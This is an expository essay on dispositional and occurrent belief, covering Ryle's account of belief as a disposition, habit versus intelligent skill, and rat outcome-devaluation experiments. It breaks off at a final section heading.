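# Dispositional and occurrent belief, and how to attribute beliefs to people and machines

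## What does it mean to believe something you are not thinking about?

Philosophers and cognitive scientists use "belief" to mean the attitude people have towards whatever they take to be true. This attitude need not involve faith, uncertainty or reflection. Most adults believe they have heads, though they rarely think about it. Philosophers of mind ask what believing consists in, and epistemologists, who study knowledge, ask when a belief is justified. Who or what can have beliefs is also disputed. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science includes human infants, animals and large language models, the AI systems that produce text, among the doubtful cases.

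To believe something is to take an attitude to a proposition, which is what a declarative sentence expresses and can be true or false. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition, so an English speaker and a German speaker can share a belief without sharing a language. People also take other attitudes to propositions. For example, one person hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life while another doubts it. Philosophers call hoping, doubting, fearing and believing "propositional attitudes". These examples come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey *Belief* (2006).

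A person has a vast number of beliefs but has only a few in mind at any moment. Someone who believes that Paris is in France still believes it while asleep, though it is not obvious what believing it then consists of. If believing something required thinking about it, people would lose most of their beliefs every time they fell asleep. The British philosopher H. H. Price gave a simple reason to accept that people believe things they are not thinking about in *The Dispositional Analysis*, from the Gifford Lectures. Price had believed since childhood, on the word of teachers, that Rome was founded in 753 BC, but had not been thinking about it all that time.

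### Dispositions and occurrences

The usual account of the sleeper distinguishes dispositions from occurrences, a distinction that applies to far more than minds. A disposition is a tendency to do something under certain conditions, and a thing can have one without exercising it. "Corina runs a six-minute mile" and "salt dissolves in water" both describe dispositions, so both can be true at midnight, when Corina is in bed and the salt is dry in its jar. "Corina is running a six-minute mile" describes an occurrence, and at midnight it is false. The two kinds of statement are still connected, because it is true that Corina runs a six-minute mile only if there are some conditions under which she would cover a mile in six minutes.

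On the usual account, which Price's Gifford Lectures set out, a statement about a disposition is equivalent to a series of conditionals: if *x* were in circumstances *C*₁, event *A* would occur in it; if *x* were in *C*₂, event *B* would occur, and so on. An elastic band would return to roughly its old length if stretched and released, and to roughly its old shape if bent. These conditionals may hold for only a short period. Sealing wax is sticky while it is in the candle flame and for perhaps ten seconds afterwards. A dispositional belief can be just as brief. A motorist on a hot afternoon may believe that there is water on the road ahead, then see a second or two later that it was a mirage.

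The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the distinction with a man called Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous, though the thought rarely comes to mind. When it does, he has the belief occurrently; the rest of the time he has it only dispositionally. Another common term for a dispositional belief is "standing belief."

### The storage picture

Many philosophers and most cognitive scientists would add that a person like Harry must have an inner representation of a proposition to believe it, and that this representation stays in memory when it is not in use. Suppose Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, and a representation of that fact enters Kai's memory. Kai thinks about other things for several days. Then, while watching a video about molluscs with a young daughter, Kai remembers the fact without trying to and tells her about it. The belief was a standing one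 from the day Kai read the fact, became occurrent when Kai retrieved it, and became a standing belief again once the conversation moved on.

Philosophers sometimes call the store a "belief box", a metaphor for how the mind uses a representation. A representation in the box serves as a premise in reasoning and a guide in planning, while a representation of the same proposition in a daydream does not. Standing beliefs can still differ from one another. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes, some come to mind more easily than others, and different prompts bring up different ones.

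If this is right, Harry's standing belief and his occurrent belief are the same item, first inactive and then in use. Philosophers who identify believing with a pattern of dispositions can less easily say this. Suppose Harry's belief that plaid ties are hideous is simply his readiness to wince at them, leave them in the shop and call them hideous when asked. A thought that crosses his mind at noon may be one exercise of that readiness, but it is hard to see how it could be the readiness itself, any more than one run could be Corina's ability to run. A strict dispositionalist may therefore conclude that there are no occurrent beliefs.

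Price described this as a disagreement about which use of the verb "believe" is basic. On the older analysis, which Price traced through Locke, Hume and Newman, the basic case of belief is an experience, such as an act of assent or a feeling of force attaching to an idea, and a standing belief is a disposition to have that experience. On the dispositional analysis, "believe" has no such basic use, unlike "fear". Someone can have a fear of adders when none are nearby, and can also feel fear on meeting one. Believing is more like having a taste for oysters. Acquiring or losing the taste is an event, but having it is not.

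Everyone in this dispute can accept that something happens when Harry looks at a tie and thinks "hideous". A neutral word for this is "judgement", the mental event of taking a proposition to be true. Some writers call the same event an occurrent belief, so the dispute is partly about terminology, but it also affects who counts as having a belief. If a judgement is itself a belief, then anyone who sincerely judges that plaid ties are hideous believes it, at least for that moment, whatever ties they later buy. If a judgement only exercises a disposition, it is evidence of belief, as one generous act is evidence of generosity, and further evidence can outweigh it.

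### Stored beliefs, tacit beliefs and dispositions to believe

So far, "dispositional belief" has meant a belief like Kai's about snails, which Kai formed on a particular day and kept. Writers also apply the term to propositions the believer has never considered, and this causes much confusion.

It seems natural to say that someone who has learned that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than 10, fewer than 11, and so on without end. Memory cannot hold a separate entry for each of these beliefs. Philosophers who think beliefs are stored in memory commonly count them as tacit beliefs, which are propositions the person could derive at once from something already stored. (They are also called "implicit beliefs", but psychologists use that phrase for attitudes that conflict with what a person consciously endorses.) A few philosophers avoid the problem by supposing that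 the mind stores something more like a map than a list of sentences. A map of the solar system with eight planets on it already shows that there are fewer than 12.

"At once" is imprecise because speed comes in degrees. Someone who believes there are eight planets can see immediately that there are fewer than 12. It follows just as strictly that the cube of the number of planets is 512, but working that out may take fifteen seconds with a pencil. The person was in a position to come to believe this, but it would be odd to say they believed it all along.

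Robert Audi's 1994 paper "Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe" distinguishes beliefs a person already has from the readiness to form new ones. He calls this readiness a disposition to believe. The clearest cases involve perception. A woman reading with her back to the window would believe that it was raining if she turned round. Until she turns, she has no opinion about the weather, and she remembers nothing from which she could work one out. Her ability to turn and see the rain is enough to give her the disposition.

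Unlike the snails and the rain, the planets are hard to classify. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives a similar example, the proposition that Ronald McDonald was never president of the United States. Hardly anyone has considered this, but nearly everyone would agree to it at once. They may have tacitly believed it already, or they may have quickly formed the belief on hearing the question. The prompt reply is the same either way, so it doesn't show which is true. Paterson (2018), in *Doxastic Dispositions*, thinks that philosophers credit people with too many beliefs because they misuse the contrast between occurrent and dispositional belief. This criticism seems fair against anyone who infers "she already believed it" from "she would say yes", since the same inference would also give the woman at the window a belief about the rain.

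### What makes a state occurrent?

The term "occurrent" is no clearer. Philosophers use it often but rarely explain it. In *Occurrent states*, Bartlett (2017) identified two accounts that most of them take for granted, and rejected both. On one account, what makes a state occurrent is that the person is conscious of it. On the other, a belief at rest is a disposition, and it becomes occurrent when the disposition manifests itself.

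Some cases challenge the view that a belief must be conscious to be occurrent. Suppose a driver deep in conversation slows down before a bend because they believe there is a speed camera beyond it. They had the same belief at breakfast, but now it is affecting how they drive, even though all their attention is on the conversation. If "occurrent" is meant to separate beliefs in use from beliefs at rest, the driver's belief about the camera is occurrent.

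If every manifestation of a belief is an occurrent belief, too many things count as occurrent beliefs. Alston (1971), in *Dispositions and Occurrences*, considers a man who believes that his boss is coming to dinner. If he wants to please his boss and knows that the boss likes Scotch and that there is none in the house, he will buy some. Buying the Scotch manifests the belief, but no one would call the purchase an occurrent belief. Restricting the account to mental manifestations does not help much, because the man's surprise when the boss fails to arrive also manifests the belief without being a belief itself.

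The manifestation account also assumes that what is dispositional cannot be an occurrence, an assumption Alston had already attacked. He found it in Gilbert Ryle, whose *The Concept of Mind* (1949) treated belief as a set of tendencies, and in Ryle's critics. Both sides reasoned that if our concept of a mental state is purely dispositional, so that we can spell it out entirely in conditionals, then the state cannot also be something going on inside the person. Alston replied that this confuses a concept with the thing it is a concept of. Someone's concept of an oak may cover only its size, its woodiness and the shape of its leaves, but oaks also have sap.

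Whether a disposition can also be an inner state of some other kind then depends on how one counts states. Alston preferred to count by causes, so that two descriptions pick out one state if what they describe makes exactly the same contribution to everything the thing does. Suppose a window pane is fragile because of its crystalline structure. By Alston's test, its fragility is that structure, and a belief is whatever feature of the brain gives the person the relevant tendencies. If every predicate with a different meaning instead picked out a different state, fragility and the structure would be two states, since "fragile" does not mean "has such-and-such crystals". But this way of counting produces far too many states. A person who believes that a plane leaves for Paris at 11.30 would board it given a strong enough wish to be in Paris, and would plant a bomb on it given a strong enough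 wish to stop all flights there. Such conditionals are endless, and it is absurd to suppose that someone who reads a departures board acquires a new state for each.

Occurrences needed a separate argument, because a lasting brain structure is not an event. Alston pointed out that we call some things occurrences merely because they are short. A flash of light, for example, may be steady while it lasts. Likewise, a tennis player's attention to a stroke could consist entirely in being ready to respond in certain ways and still be an occurrence, because the readiness is brief. Price's motorist seems to be another example, with a belief that is a disposition and lasts two seconds.

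Alston claimed only that it is reasonable to count states by their causes, and this can be challenged. Paterson denies that dispositions are identical with their causal bases even in individual cases, arguing that a single disposition can have more than one basis. Alston's argument blocks the inference from "belief is a dispositional concept" to "no belief is an event". But it does not show that the thought that crosses Harry's mind at noon is an occurrent belief, because the brain feature behind his dispositions was there at breakfast and the thought was not.

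Bartlett proposes that occurrent states are active states. This definition no longer requires them to be conscious, and it no longer defines them by contrast with dispositions. By "active", Bartlett means that the state's own neural properties are changing. One could instead call a state active when it is affecting other states or behaviour. In principle, a stored representation might guide the driver's foot without changing, just as a banister guides a hand down the stairs. If affecting behaviour is enough, the belief about the speed camera is occurrent. On Bartlett's version, we would have to know more about the driver's brain to tell.

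### Believing without being disposed to judge

Harry's case suggests that believing something you are not thinking about means being ready to judge it true when it comes up. This account of standing belief appeals especially to philosophers who think all mental content derives from conscious experience. They need to explain how a sleeper's belief can be about anything, and they can answer that it gets its content from the conscious judgement the sleeper is disposed to make.

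Schiller, in *Phenomenal Dispositions*, argues that the formula is false. Schiller first puts it in its best form. A disposition merely to have the thought would not be enough, since a person who often daydreams about leaving the office on a dragon does not believe that this will happen. The thought has to be a judgement. Schiller takes the definition from Scott Soames: to judge is to ascribe a property to an object in a way that commits the thinker to its having that property. The formula then implies a conditional:

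> If *S* believes that *p*, then, were the question whether *p* to occur to *S*, *S* would judge that *p*.

In the counterexample, a man called Tom rides a stationary bike at his university gym with his office keys in the cupholder. He usually pockets the keys afterwards, crosses campus, unlocks his office and eats the energy bar on his desk. Today he leaves the keys behind and sets off as usual. Schiller says that Tom believes the keys are in his pocket, because he is on his way to open a door that he knows he cannot open without them. Suppose Tom would realise straight away that the keys were still at the gym if anyone asked whether he had them. Then he believes that they are in his pocket but is disposed to judge that they are not.

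Schiller adds details to the story to answer the objection that Tom is only following a habit and has no belief about the keys either way. Tom thinks of fetching something from his car, whose key is on the same ring. He decides to use the side entrance, which needs a key, instead of the front entrance, which doesn't. His office manager has told him to have a copy made the next time he is out with his keys, and he plans to do it after his snack. These thoughts and plans aren't part of his routine, but they make sense if he believes he has the keys. Schiller also compares Tom with a second man who did pocket his keys and is crossing campus in the same frame of mind. If habit fully explains Tom's behavior, it should fully explain the second man's too. Then neither man believes he has his keys, which seems hard to accept.

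Another reply is that Tom really believes that the keys are at the gym, since that is what he would judge if asked. But this supposed belief has no influence on anything he does. He is also unlike the people in some better-known examples who sincerely assert one thing and act on another. Until someone asks, nothing in Tom's behaviour suggests that he thinks the keys are at the gym.

A more serious worry is that the question changes Tom's mind. One might say that he was disposed to judge that he had the keys, but being asked made him remember, which removed the disposition before he could exercise it. Philosophers call a disposition "finkish" when the conditions that should trigger it also remove it. Schiller objects that in the standard examples a separate mechanism removes the disposition, whereas here one event, Tom's considering the question, is both the trigger and the remover. This objection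 is not wholly convincing, because considering whether one has one's keys might well involve two steps, a ready answer and a search of memory, with the search sometimes finishing first. Even so, a defender who calls the disposition finkish has given up the conditional as it stands, because it was meant to describe what Tom would judge on considering the question, and he would judge that the keys are at the gym.

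The example counts against a narrow form of dispositionalism, on which only judgements manifest a belief. Schiller accepts that it does not count against a broader form, which also includes dispositions to behave. On the broader form, Tom's choice of the side entrance can manifest his belief as well as any judgement could. If someone stops him there and asks about his keys, his first answer will be that they are at the gym. He is more likely to express the belief that led him across campus in his next remark, that he thought he had them on him.

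## What did Ryle mean by calling belief a disposition?

Tom's actions showed his belief about his keys, though his first answer to a question would not have. In *The Concept of Mind*, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1949) gave such actions as much weight as anything a person says. He wrote the book to argue against the idea that a mind is a second, hidden thing inside the body, which he mocked as "the ghost in the machine". On that view, believing happens in private, and a person's conduct is at most a symptom of it. Ryle thought that "believe" does not name a private event.

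### The skater on thin ice

Ryle's example is a man who believes that the ice on a pond is dangerously thin. He tells himself and others so without hesitating, agrees when others say it, objects when they deny it, and draws conclusions from it. He is also prone to skate warily, shudder, picture accidents and warn other skaters. Ryle calls the first group "theoretical moves" and the second "executive and imaginative moves", and adds that the believer also tends to have certain feelings. We can call these theoretical and practical dispositions, though Ryle does not use those labels in the passage.

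The man treats the proposition as true in what he asserts and argues, which is the theoretical side of his belief, and in his conduct, imagination and feelings, which is the practical side. A warning uses words but is still practical, so the division is not between speech and action. Nor is it between what others can see and what they cannot, since picturing an accident is practical but just as private as silently drawing a conclusion.

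Ryle treats what a man says about thin ice and what he does and feels about it as two sides of one belief. He says that all these items "hang together on a common propositional hook", meaning that anyone describing them would have to mention thin ice each time. The man shudders at the thought of thin ice, for example, and warns people about thin ice. Someone who talks about the danger and then skates happily into the middle has part of the pattern that makes up a single belief, rather than a theoretical belief without a second, practical one.

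Earlier in the book Ryle describes the opposite mismatch. A skater insists, to himself as well as to others, that the ice will bear his weight. But he keeps to the edge of the pond, calls his children away from the middle and keeps an eye on the life-belts. Ryle says that this man "has his qualms", which is weaker than saying that he believes the ice will break. Ryle gives the man's silent assurances to himself no more authority than his spoken ones, and he thinks people judge their own conduct in much the same way as they judge other people's. He does not say how much of the pattern someone needs before "believes" is the right word. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, adopts Ryle's approach and allows for cases in which neither "believes" nor "doesn't believe" is quite right.

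### One disposition, many kinds of exercise

Ryle thought many philosophers looked for an inner act of believing because they had the wrong sort of disposition in mind. Brittle glass does one thing, which is to shatter when struck, and a habitual smoker does more or less one thing too. Ryle calls these dispositions single-track. A hard object, by contrast, resists pressure, gives out a sharp sound when struck, hurts anyone who bumps into it, and makes a rubber ball bounce. Spelling out what we mean by calling an animal gregarious would take an endless series of conditionals. Human character is at least as varied. To convey the kind of pride the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice* had, Jane Austen had to show her acting, speaking, thinking and feeling in a great many situations, because no single reaction was typical of it.

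The verbs reflect this. A baker can be baking now, but a grocer is never "grocing", only doing particular tasks such as weighing tea or wrapping butter. Ryle thought that philosophers had reasoned about belief like someone who insists that solicitors must have one special activity that makes them solicitors. Since we only ever see solicitors doing things like drafting wills and defending clients, that person would have to conclude that they do their solicitoring behind locked doors. Similarly, Ryle thought, philosophers never observed anyone performing an act of believing, so they placed the act inside the mind.

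He supports the diagnosis with the example of a man who often tells himself, with a feeling of confidence, "The earth is round." We wouldn't be satisfied that the man believed this unless he also inferred, imagined, said and did many other things that fit with it. If he did those other things, we would be satisfied that he believed it even if we had excellent reason to think that he never repeated the sentence to himself. So the inner assertion is neither sufficient nor necessary for belief.

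That seems right about standing beliefs, and it would be hard to explain if a standing belief were only a readiness to make inner assertions. But it does not affect the view that a sincere judgement is itself a brief, occurrent belief.

"Know" also stands for a disposition, but Ryle thinks it is a different type from "believe". "Know" is a capacity verb, like words for skills, and implies that the person can get something right. "Believe" is a tendency verb and does not imply this. Saying that a dog can howl at the moon means only that we should not count on its silence, whereas saying that it tends to howl means that we can expect it to howl. Beliefs, like loyalties and habits, can be obstinate, wavering or fanatical, but knowledge cannot. We ask how someone knows something, as we ask how a sailor ties a clove-hitch, but we ask why someone believes something, as we ask why the sailor always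 ties granny-knots.

This difference hardly shows on the pond. The man who knows that the ice is thin and the man who only believes it skate with the same caution and give the same warnings. The second may even claim to know, until someone asks him how he found out. Their caution is therefore good evidence that they believe the ice is thin, but weak evidence that they know it. Ryle doesn't draw this conclusion, but if belief is a tendency, then showing that someone *could* defend a proposition, as a debater can defend either side, does not show that they believe it.

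### A licence to infer

Ryle also gave an account of what we do when we say that someone believes something, starting from scientific laws. A person who has learned that longer pendulums swing more slowly can measure two pendulums and work out which will be slower. Ryle compared the law to a season ticket and called it an "inference-ticket", because it entitles its holder to move from one fact to another.

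A statement about someone's dispositions is the same sort of inference ticket, except that it covers one person. If we know that John Doe knows French, and we learn that he has read a telegram in French, we may infer that he understood it. If we know that Jones believes the ice is thin, we may expect him to keep to the edge, and we can explain why he called his children back this morning. Nobody could list all the exceptions. We still say that John Doe knows French if he fails to reply when he is asleep, drunk or in a panic, or if he can't follow a technical treatise. Ryle thought "knows French" was vague, but he didn't consider that a fault.

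On this view, a belief explains an action without being an event that sets it off. A glass broke because a stone hit it and because it was brittle, but these are two sorts of explanation. Ryle also gives the example of a man who passes his neighbour the salt out of politeness. He passes it at that moment because he heard the neighbour ask for it. Jones's belief about the ice would correspond to the politeness, and his arrival at the pond to the request.

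Ryle went further and denied that such statements report any state of affairs, hidden or observable. His opponents assume that something must be going on inside John Doe all the time to support our inferences, as rails support a train. Ryle replied that they infer this from the fact that our ordinary inferences work. By their own standard, that inference would need something further to support it, and so on without end.

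The reply shows that we can use the word without first discovering a hidden process, just as people could tell that glass was brittle long before they knew anything about its structure. But it does not show that there is no process to discover. A scientist who asks what makes glass brittle can examine the glass for evidence beyond the fact that it breaks. Alston's point about oaks and their sap applies here too.

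### Can the tendencies define the belief?

For Ryle, a person can hold a belief without ever showing it, just as a glass can be brittle even if nothing ever strikes it. Suppose a woman hears that the ice on a pond is thin, leaves for the tropics that afternoon, and never thinks about the pond again. Ryle can say that she believed the ice was thin, because she would have skated warily if she had gone skating there.

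Concealed beliefs are a harder case for Ryle. Suppose a man who runs a café beside a pond believes that the ice is thin, but tells everyone it is safe because skaters buy his hot chocolate. Nearly everything he says in public suggests that he believes the opposite. Ryle can still say that the man believes the ice is thin, because Ryle's list includes what the man tells himself, imagines and feels. Ryle would have to deny that the man had the belief only if it would not show in thought, feeling or action under any conditions, and it is not obvious that this denial would be wrong.

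The café owner example raises a difficulty, however, because what he does about the ice depends on what he wants. In *Perceiving* (1957), Roderick Chisholm turned this into an objection to a whole family of theories. He was defending the Austrian philosopher Franz Brentano's thesis that attitudes such as believing and seeking, unlike anything merely physical, can be directed at what does not exist. For example, Diogenes could look for an honest man even if there were none, but he could not sit in a tub unless there was a tub. Chisholm asked whether anyone could define such attitudes in words that apply equally well to things without minds.

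He took expectation as the most promising case, because an expected event either happens or it doesn't. The definition he tested runs roughly as follows:

> *S* expects event *E* if *S* is in a bodily state that would be fulfilled if and only if *E* occurred, or disrupted if and only if *E* did not occur.

"Fulfilled" and "disrupted" would then need a physiological meaning, such as reinforcement and shock.

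Suppose that Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within twenty-five minutes. He might meet her, take her for someone else and feel no fulfilment, or he might take a stranger for his aunt and be content. To rule out these cases, we have to add that Jones *perceives* that the woman is his aunt. But if he believes that the railway station is the bus terminal, meeting her there would surprise him, so we must also mention what he *believes*. If he doesn't care much about his aunt, or has more pressing desires, he may feel no fulfilment or shock whether or not he meets her, so we must also mention what he *wants*. Each addition uses a psychological word of the kind that the definition was supposed to avoid.

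Someone who believes the ice is thin will skate warily if he wants to stay dry and thinks the water is deep. If he thinks the water only comes up to his ankles, or if he wants to fall in, he may go straight across. A belief leads to behaviour only together with other beliefs and desires, so no single belief has its own list of behaviours. The problem appears briefly in Ryle's own discussion, where he says that a man who knows the ice is thin will act in the ways described if he also *cares* whether it is thin or thick.

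Chisholm considered a way round this from the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite. Roughly, Braithwaite held that to believe a proposition is to be ready to act in a way that would satisfy one's desires if the proposition were true. Chisholm's counterexample was the people who went over Niagara Falls. They wanted to survive and correctly believed that the water at the bottom was deep, but their actions did not get them what they wanted. The definition also uses the idea of desire, which would itself need a definition. Chisholm left open that some of the simple expectations we attribute to infants and animals might be definable in bodily terms.

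The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* argues that Ryle never tried to translate statements about the mind into conditionals about what people would do. It rejects the standard reading, on which he was a behaviourist who wanted to translate every such statement and so reduce belief to behaviour. Such translations must fail, partly because the list of conditionals never ends and partly because the exceptions mention the person's mind again. But Ryle himself said that the list was endless, and he put imagining and inferring on it. He was reminding his readers that we support or dispute a claim about what someone believes largely by pointing to what the person says and does in the circumstances.

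This reading fits the thin-ice passage well. Ryle describes even the shudders there as shudders at thin ice, and someone trying to remove the mind from the description would not do that. But the older reading also has some support in the text. Ryle wrote that, roughly speaking, the mind is the topic of testable hypothetical propositions, and he introduced dispositions with the examples of sugar lumps and panes of glass.

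Without the reduction, Ryle's description cannot explain belief to someone who doesn't already understand wanting, noticing and imagining. It also doesn't allow an observer to infer a belief from a single action, because the same action fits many combinations of belief and desire. The observer has to work out the skater's beliefs and desires together.

### Skating warily

Skating warily, one of the items on Ryle's list, is something a person does at a particular time, so it isn't merely a disposition. But a film of the skater might not show whether he was being wary or only slow. Ryle nevertheless denied that wariness is a second, inner activity that accompanies the skating. If it were, he argued, the man could stop skating and carry on with the wariness alone, as someone who hums while walking can stop walking and go on humming.

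Ryle thought that "warily" partly predicts what the man would do if the ice cracked, but that this is not all it means. A careful driver who has not foreseen a runaway donkey is still ready for one, and would show it if one appeared. But we can order someone to take care now, and it makes no sense to order anyone to be likely to do something. Care also has a beginning and an end, and it can be tiring.

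Ryle concluded that some statements, which he called "mongrel categorical", both report an event and relate it to a disposition. His main example is the reproach "You would miss the last train", which reports that the person missed the train and adds that this was to be expected. Bäckström and Gustafsson (2017), in *Skill, Drill, and Intelligent Performance*, draw attention to another of his examples, a bird that is migrating. "It is migrating" reports only one event, the flight south, but it also implies that the bird belongs to a kind that makes such journeys, and so it explains the flight. Similarly, "He is skating warily" reports a single performance and presents it as an exercise of a wider readiness. Ryle can therefore say that a man is acting on a belief at a particular moment, even if only in how he moves his feet, without supposing that a thought is passing through his mind.

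### The regress argument

Someone might still insist that the thought has to be there. If the man's caution is intelligent, and not just luck or a twitch, surely he must first have considered a rule such as "keep to the edge when the ice is thin". Ryle called this view the intellectualist legend. His argument against it appeared first in a lecture, where Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, compared the legend to a world in which everyone hopes to borrow money and nobody has any. In outline:

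1. Suppose that an act is intelligent only if an intelligent act of considering a rule came before it.
2. Considering a rule is itself an act, which people can do intelligently or stupidly.
3. So an intelligent act of considering a rule needs another one before it, and that one needs another.
4. Nobody, therefore, could ever begin to act intelligently.

Since people do act intelligently, the supposition is false. In the book, Ryle finds the problem both in choosing a rule and in applying it. A hero about to rescue a drowning man has to think of the right maxim and not of a recipe, and if thinking of the right one is intelligent, the legend requires him to have reflected on that beforehand. The problem arises again when a general rule has to be applied to a particular situation, so a soldier can accept every principle in Clausewitz and still command badly.

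An example in the lecture that bears more directly on belief is a pupil who understands an argument's premises and conclusion but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts and recites this too, but still doesn't see that the conclusion follows, and more propositions of the same kind won't help. Ryle took the puzzle from Lewis Carroll and answered that knowing a rule of inference is knowing how to do something. He lists drawing conclusions among a believer's tendencies, so we can't replace that tendency with a longer list of propositions the believer assents to.

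In *Know How* (2011), Jason Stanley objected that the argument works only if being guided by knowledge requires a separate act of reciting it to oneself. Knowledge might instead guide an action directly, which would avoid the regress. Bäckström and Gustafsson answer that Ryle's target was wider, since he rejected every attempt to explain intelligent behaviour as unintelligent behaviour with some extra feature added. Ryle's lecture does consider the idea that a good chess player knows the maxims only "implicitly", and he replied that a fool might have the same implicit knowledge and play just as badly.

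The reply is fair, but it is no longer a regress argument, because if the knowledge is silent, the player has no endless series of acts to get through. Someone who thinks that beliefs are stored representations would still have to explain how using knowledge well differs from merely having it, and could try to do so by describing how the mind retrieves and applies those representations. The regress does rule out the cruder picture, in which the skater must tell himself that the ice is thin before his belief can lead him to avoid the middle of the pond. Ryle did not deny that people often plan before they act.

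### Habit and intelligent capacity

Ryle also denied that the skater's caution is only a habit, even though the skater does not need to think before he acts. He distinguished habits from intelligent capacities, both of which people can acquire by learning. Each performance of a pure habit is "a replica of its predecessors", whereas someone exercising an intelligent capacity is still learning, so each performance is "modified by its predecessors".

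Ryle contrasts an adult walking along a pavement with a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark and a high wind. The pedestrian walks by habit and doesn't need to mind his steps, while the mountaineer tests each foothold, is ready for emergencies, and reuses any trick that works and tries to improve it. Teachers instil habits by drill, which consists of repetition and has succeeded when a recruit can slope arms in his sleep. They teach skills such as map reading, which nobody expects a soldier to do in his sleep, by training. This includes some drill but also uses criticism and example to develop the pupil's own judgement. Ryle adds that a person acting from pure habit does not act on purpose, and may be unable to report what he did even immediately afterwards.

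Belief doesn't fit neatly under either heading. Ryle compares beliefs to habits because people can slip into them and give them up, and because having either one doesn't imply getting anything right. But a belief can be exercised in countless ways, while a pure habit is exercised in only one. Tom's usual walk across campus could exactly repeat yesterday's, but his choice of the side entrance could not.

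The philosopher Lars Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting automatically*, accepts the regress argument but thinks that the contrast between skill and habit does not hold. Many habits are not automatic. Someone who habitually takes an afternoon walk or goes to Madeira every spring can give the habit as a reason for declining an invitation. When we do call an action automatic, we may mean nearly opposite things. Sometimes we are explaining a mistake, as with William James's man who goes upstairs to dress for dinner and absent-mindedly undresses and gets into bed. At other times we are explaining a success and indicating mastery, as with Hertzberg's example of someone who can negotiate London traffic while discussing Kant's categories and says that he finds his way automatically.

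Hertzberg accuses Ryle of conflating two descriptions of a man acting from blind habit. Ryle says that the man doesn't need to mind what he is doing, which can be praise, and in the next sentence that he "does not exercise care, vigilance, or criticism", which is a complaint. Hertzberg argues that Ryle could not draw his contrast if he considered only successful performances.

Bäckström and Gustafsson had already defended Ryle along different lines. They read his distinction as one between categories, which differ in the questions it makes sense to ask. If a clown trips on purpose, we can ask who taught him to do it and whether it was hard to learn. Those questions make sense even if he is a prodigy who replies that nobody taught him. If a response is purely automatic, we can ask only when it became a habit, or why he tends to react like that. They also point out that Ryle did not think skill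 had to be slow or laborious. A tennis player absorbed in a match is thinking, in Ryle's sense, because he is applying what he has learned to situations he has not met before.

Hertzberg accepts that this test separates skills from reflex-like responses, but not that it separates skills from habits. We can ask the London driver where he learned to drive like that, so by this test his automatic driving is a skill.

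The driver is a problem for Ryle because he shows one of Ryle's marks of habit without the other. He isn't attending to the traffic, but he can't be producing replicas, because traffic is never the same twice. If he brakes in time for a cyclist, he also has the readiness that Ryle ascribed to the careful driver. Ryle could keep his contrast by dropping one of the marks. If he classified performances only by whether they adjust to new circumstances, a great deal of automatic behaviour would count as intelligent. Classifying them only by whether the agent is paying attention would allow habits to be far more flexible than replicas. Ryle assumed that inattention and rigidity go together, but that needs to be tested by experiment.

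## How can habit be told apart from deliberation?

Hertzberg's London driver steers automatically but not rigidly, so inattention alone is a poor sign of habit. Psychologists look instead at what an action depends on. Roughly, they use "deliberation" to mean working out what to think or do by weighing reasons or expected outcomes, and "habit" to mean a learned response that a cue triggers without that weighing. The cue might be a place, a time of day or the previous step in a routine. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) review evidence that such cues can trigger a habit directly, without first activating a goal.

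This contrast cuts across Ryle's two sides of a belief. The belief that the ice is thin can show itself in any of four ways:

| | By deliberation | By habit |
|---|---|---|
| **Theoretical side** | Arguing from the week's temperatures that the ice is thin | Reciting "the ice is thin" by rote |
| **Practical side** | Planning a detour round the pond | Slowing down unthinkingly at the edge |

Either speech or bodily movement can be habitual or deliberate. A park keeper who has warned visitors all winter may say "the ice is thin" with as little thought as a skater gives to slowing down. Habit and deliberation can also work together. Kool and colleagues (2018) give the example of a driver who habitually checks the traffic reports before leaving work. The driver then deliberates by using the reports to plan a route.

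Habit differs from dispositional belief, as deliberation does from occurrent belief. A skater who read a notice about the ice this morning has a standing belief but hasn't yet formed a habit. Another may slow down by the boathouse every winter because a factory's warm water used to thin the ice there, even though she knows the factory has closed and no longer believes the ice is thin. Deliberation also relies on many beliefs that never come to mind. A skater planning a detour assumes, without thinking about it, that the bank will bear his weight. And the thought "that ice looks thin" can occur to someone who isn't deliberating.

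### Spoiling the reward

A skater who slows down from habit can look just like one who slows down on purpose. The difference appears when something changes. Blaisdell (2017), in *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning*, mentions an experiment from 1908 in which rats that knew a maze well ran into the end wall after the experimenters shortened the alley. Later researchers have more often changed the value of the reward. The standard test, known as outcome devaluation, comes from an experiment that the psychologists Adams and Dickinson published in 1981:

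1. A rat learns to press a lever for food.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenters pair the food with a mild toxin that makes the rat ill, until it is reluctant to eat the food.
3. They return the rat to the lever and count its presses. The lever no longer delivers anything.

The experimenters made the rats ill away from the lever so that they could not associate feeling sick with pressing. They withheld food in the last stage because otherwise a rat could press, receive the disgusting food, and learn from that to stop. Devaluation reduced pressing at once, so the rats must have combined two things they had learned separately: that pressing brings this food, and that this food is now disgusting.

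In 1985, Colwill and Rescorla ruled out the possibility that the illness had just made the rats less eager for anything. They taught each rat two actions with different rewards, for example pressing a lever for sugar solution and pulling a chain for food pellets. After the experimenters spoiled one of the rewards, the rats did less of the action that had earned it, but not of the other.

Rats with only moderate practice behave in this way. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) recount in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that after much longer practice, rats keep pressing for the devalued food. Psychologists then call the pressing a habit. The rats may still have learned that the food is bad. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats that pressed as much as ever for devalued food went to the food tray less often than rats whose food was still good,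 so what they had learned about the food affected their visits to the tray but not their pressing.

Insensitivity to devaluation doesn't always come from long practice either. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats ignored the devaluation after two or eight training sessions, responded to it after 16, and ignored it again after 31. Two sessions were hardly enough to form an ingrained habit, so perhaps those rats had not yet learned exactly what the lever did.

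### When does an action show belief?

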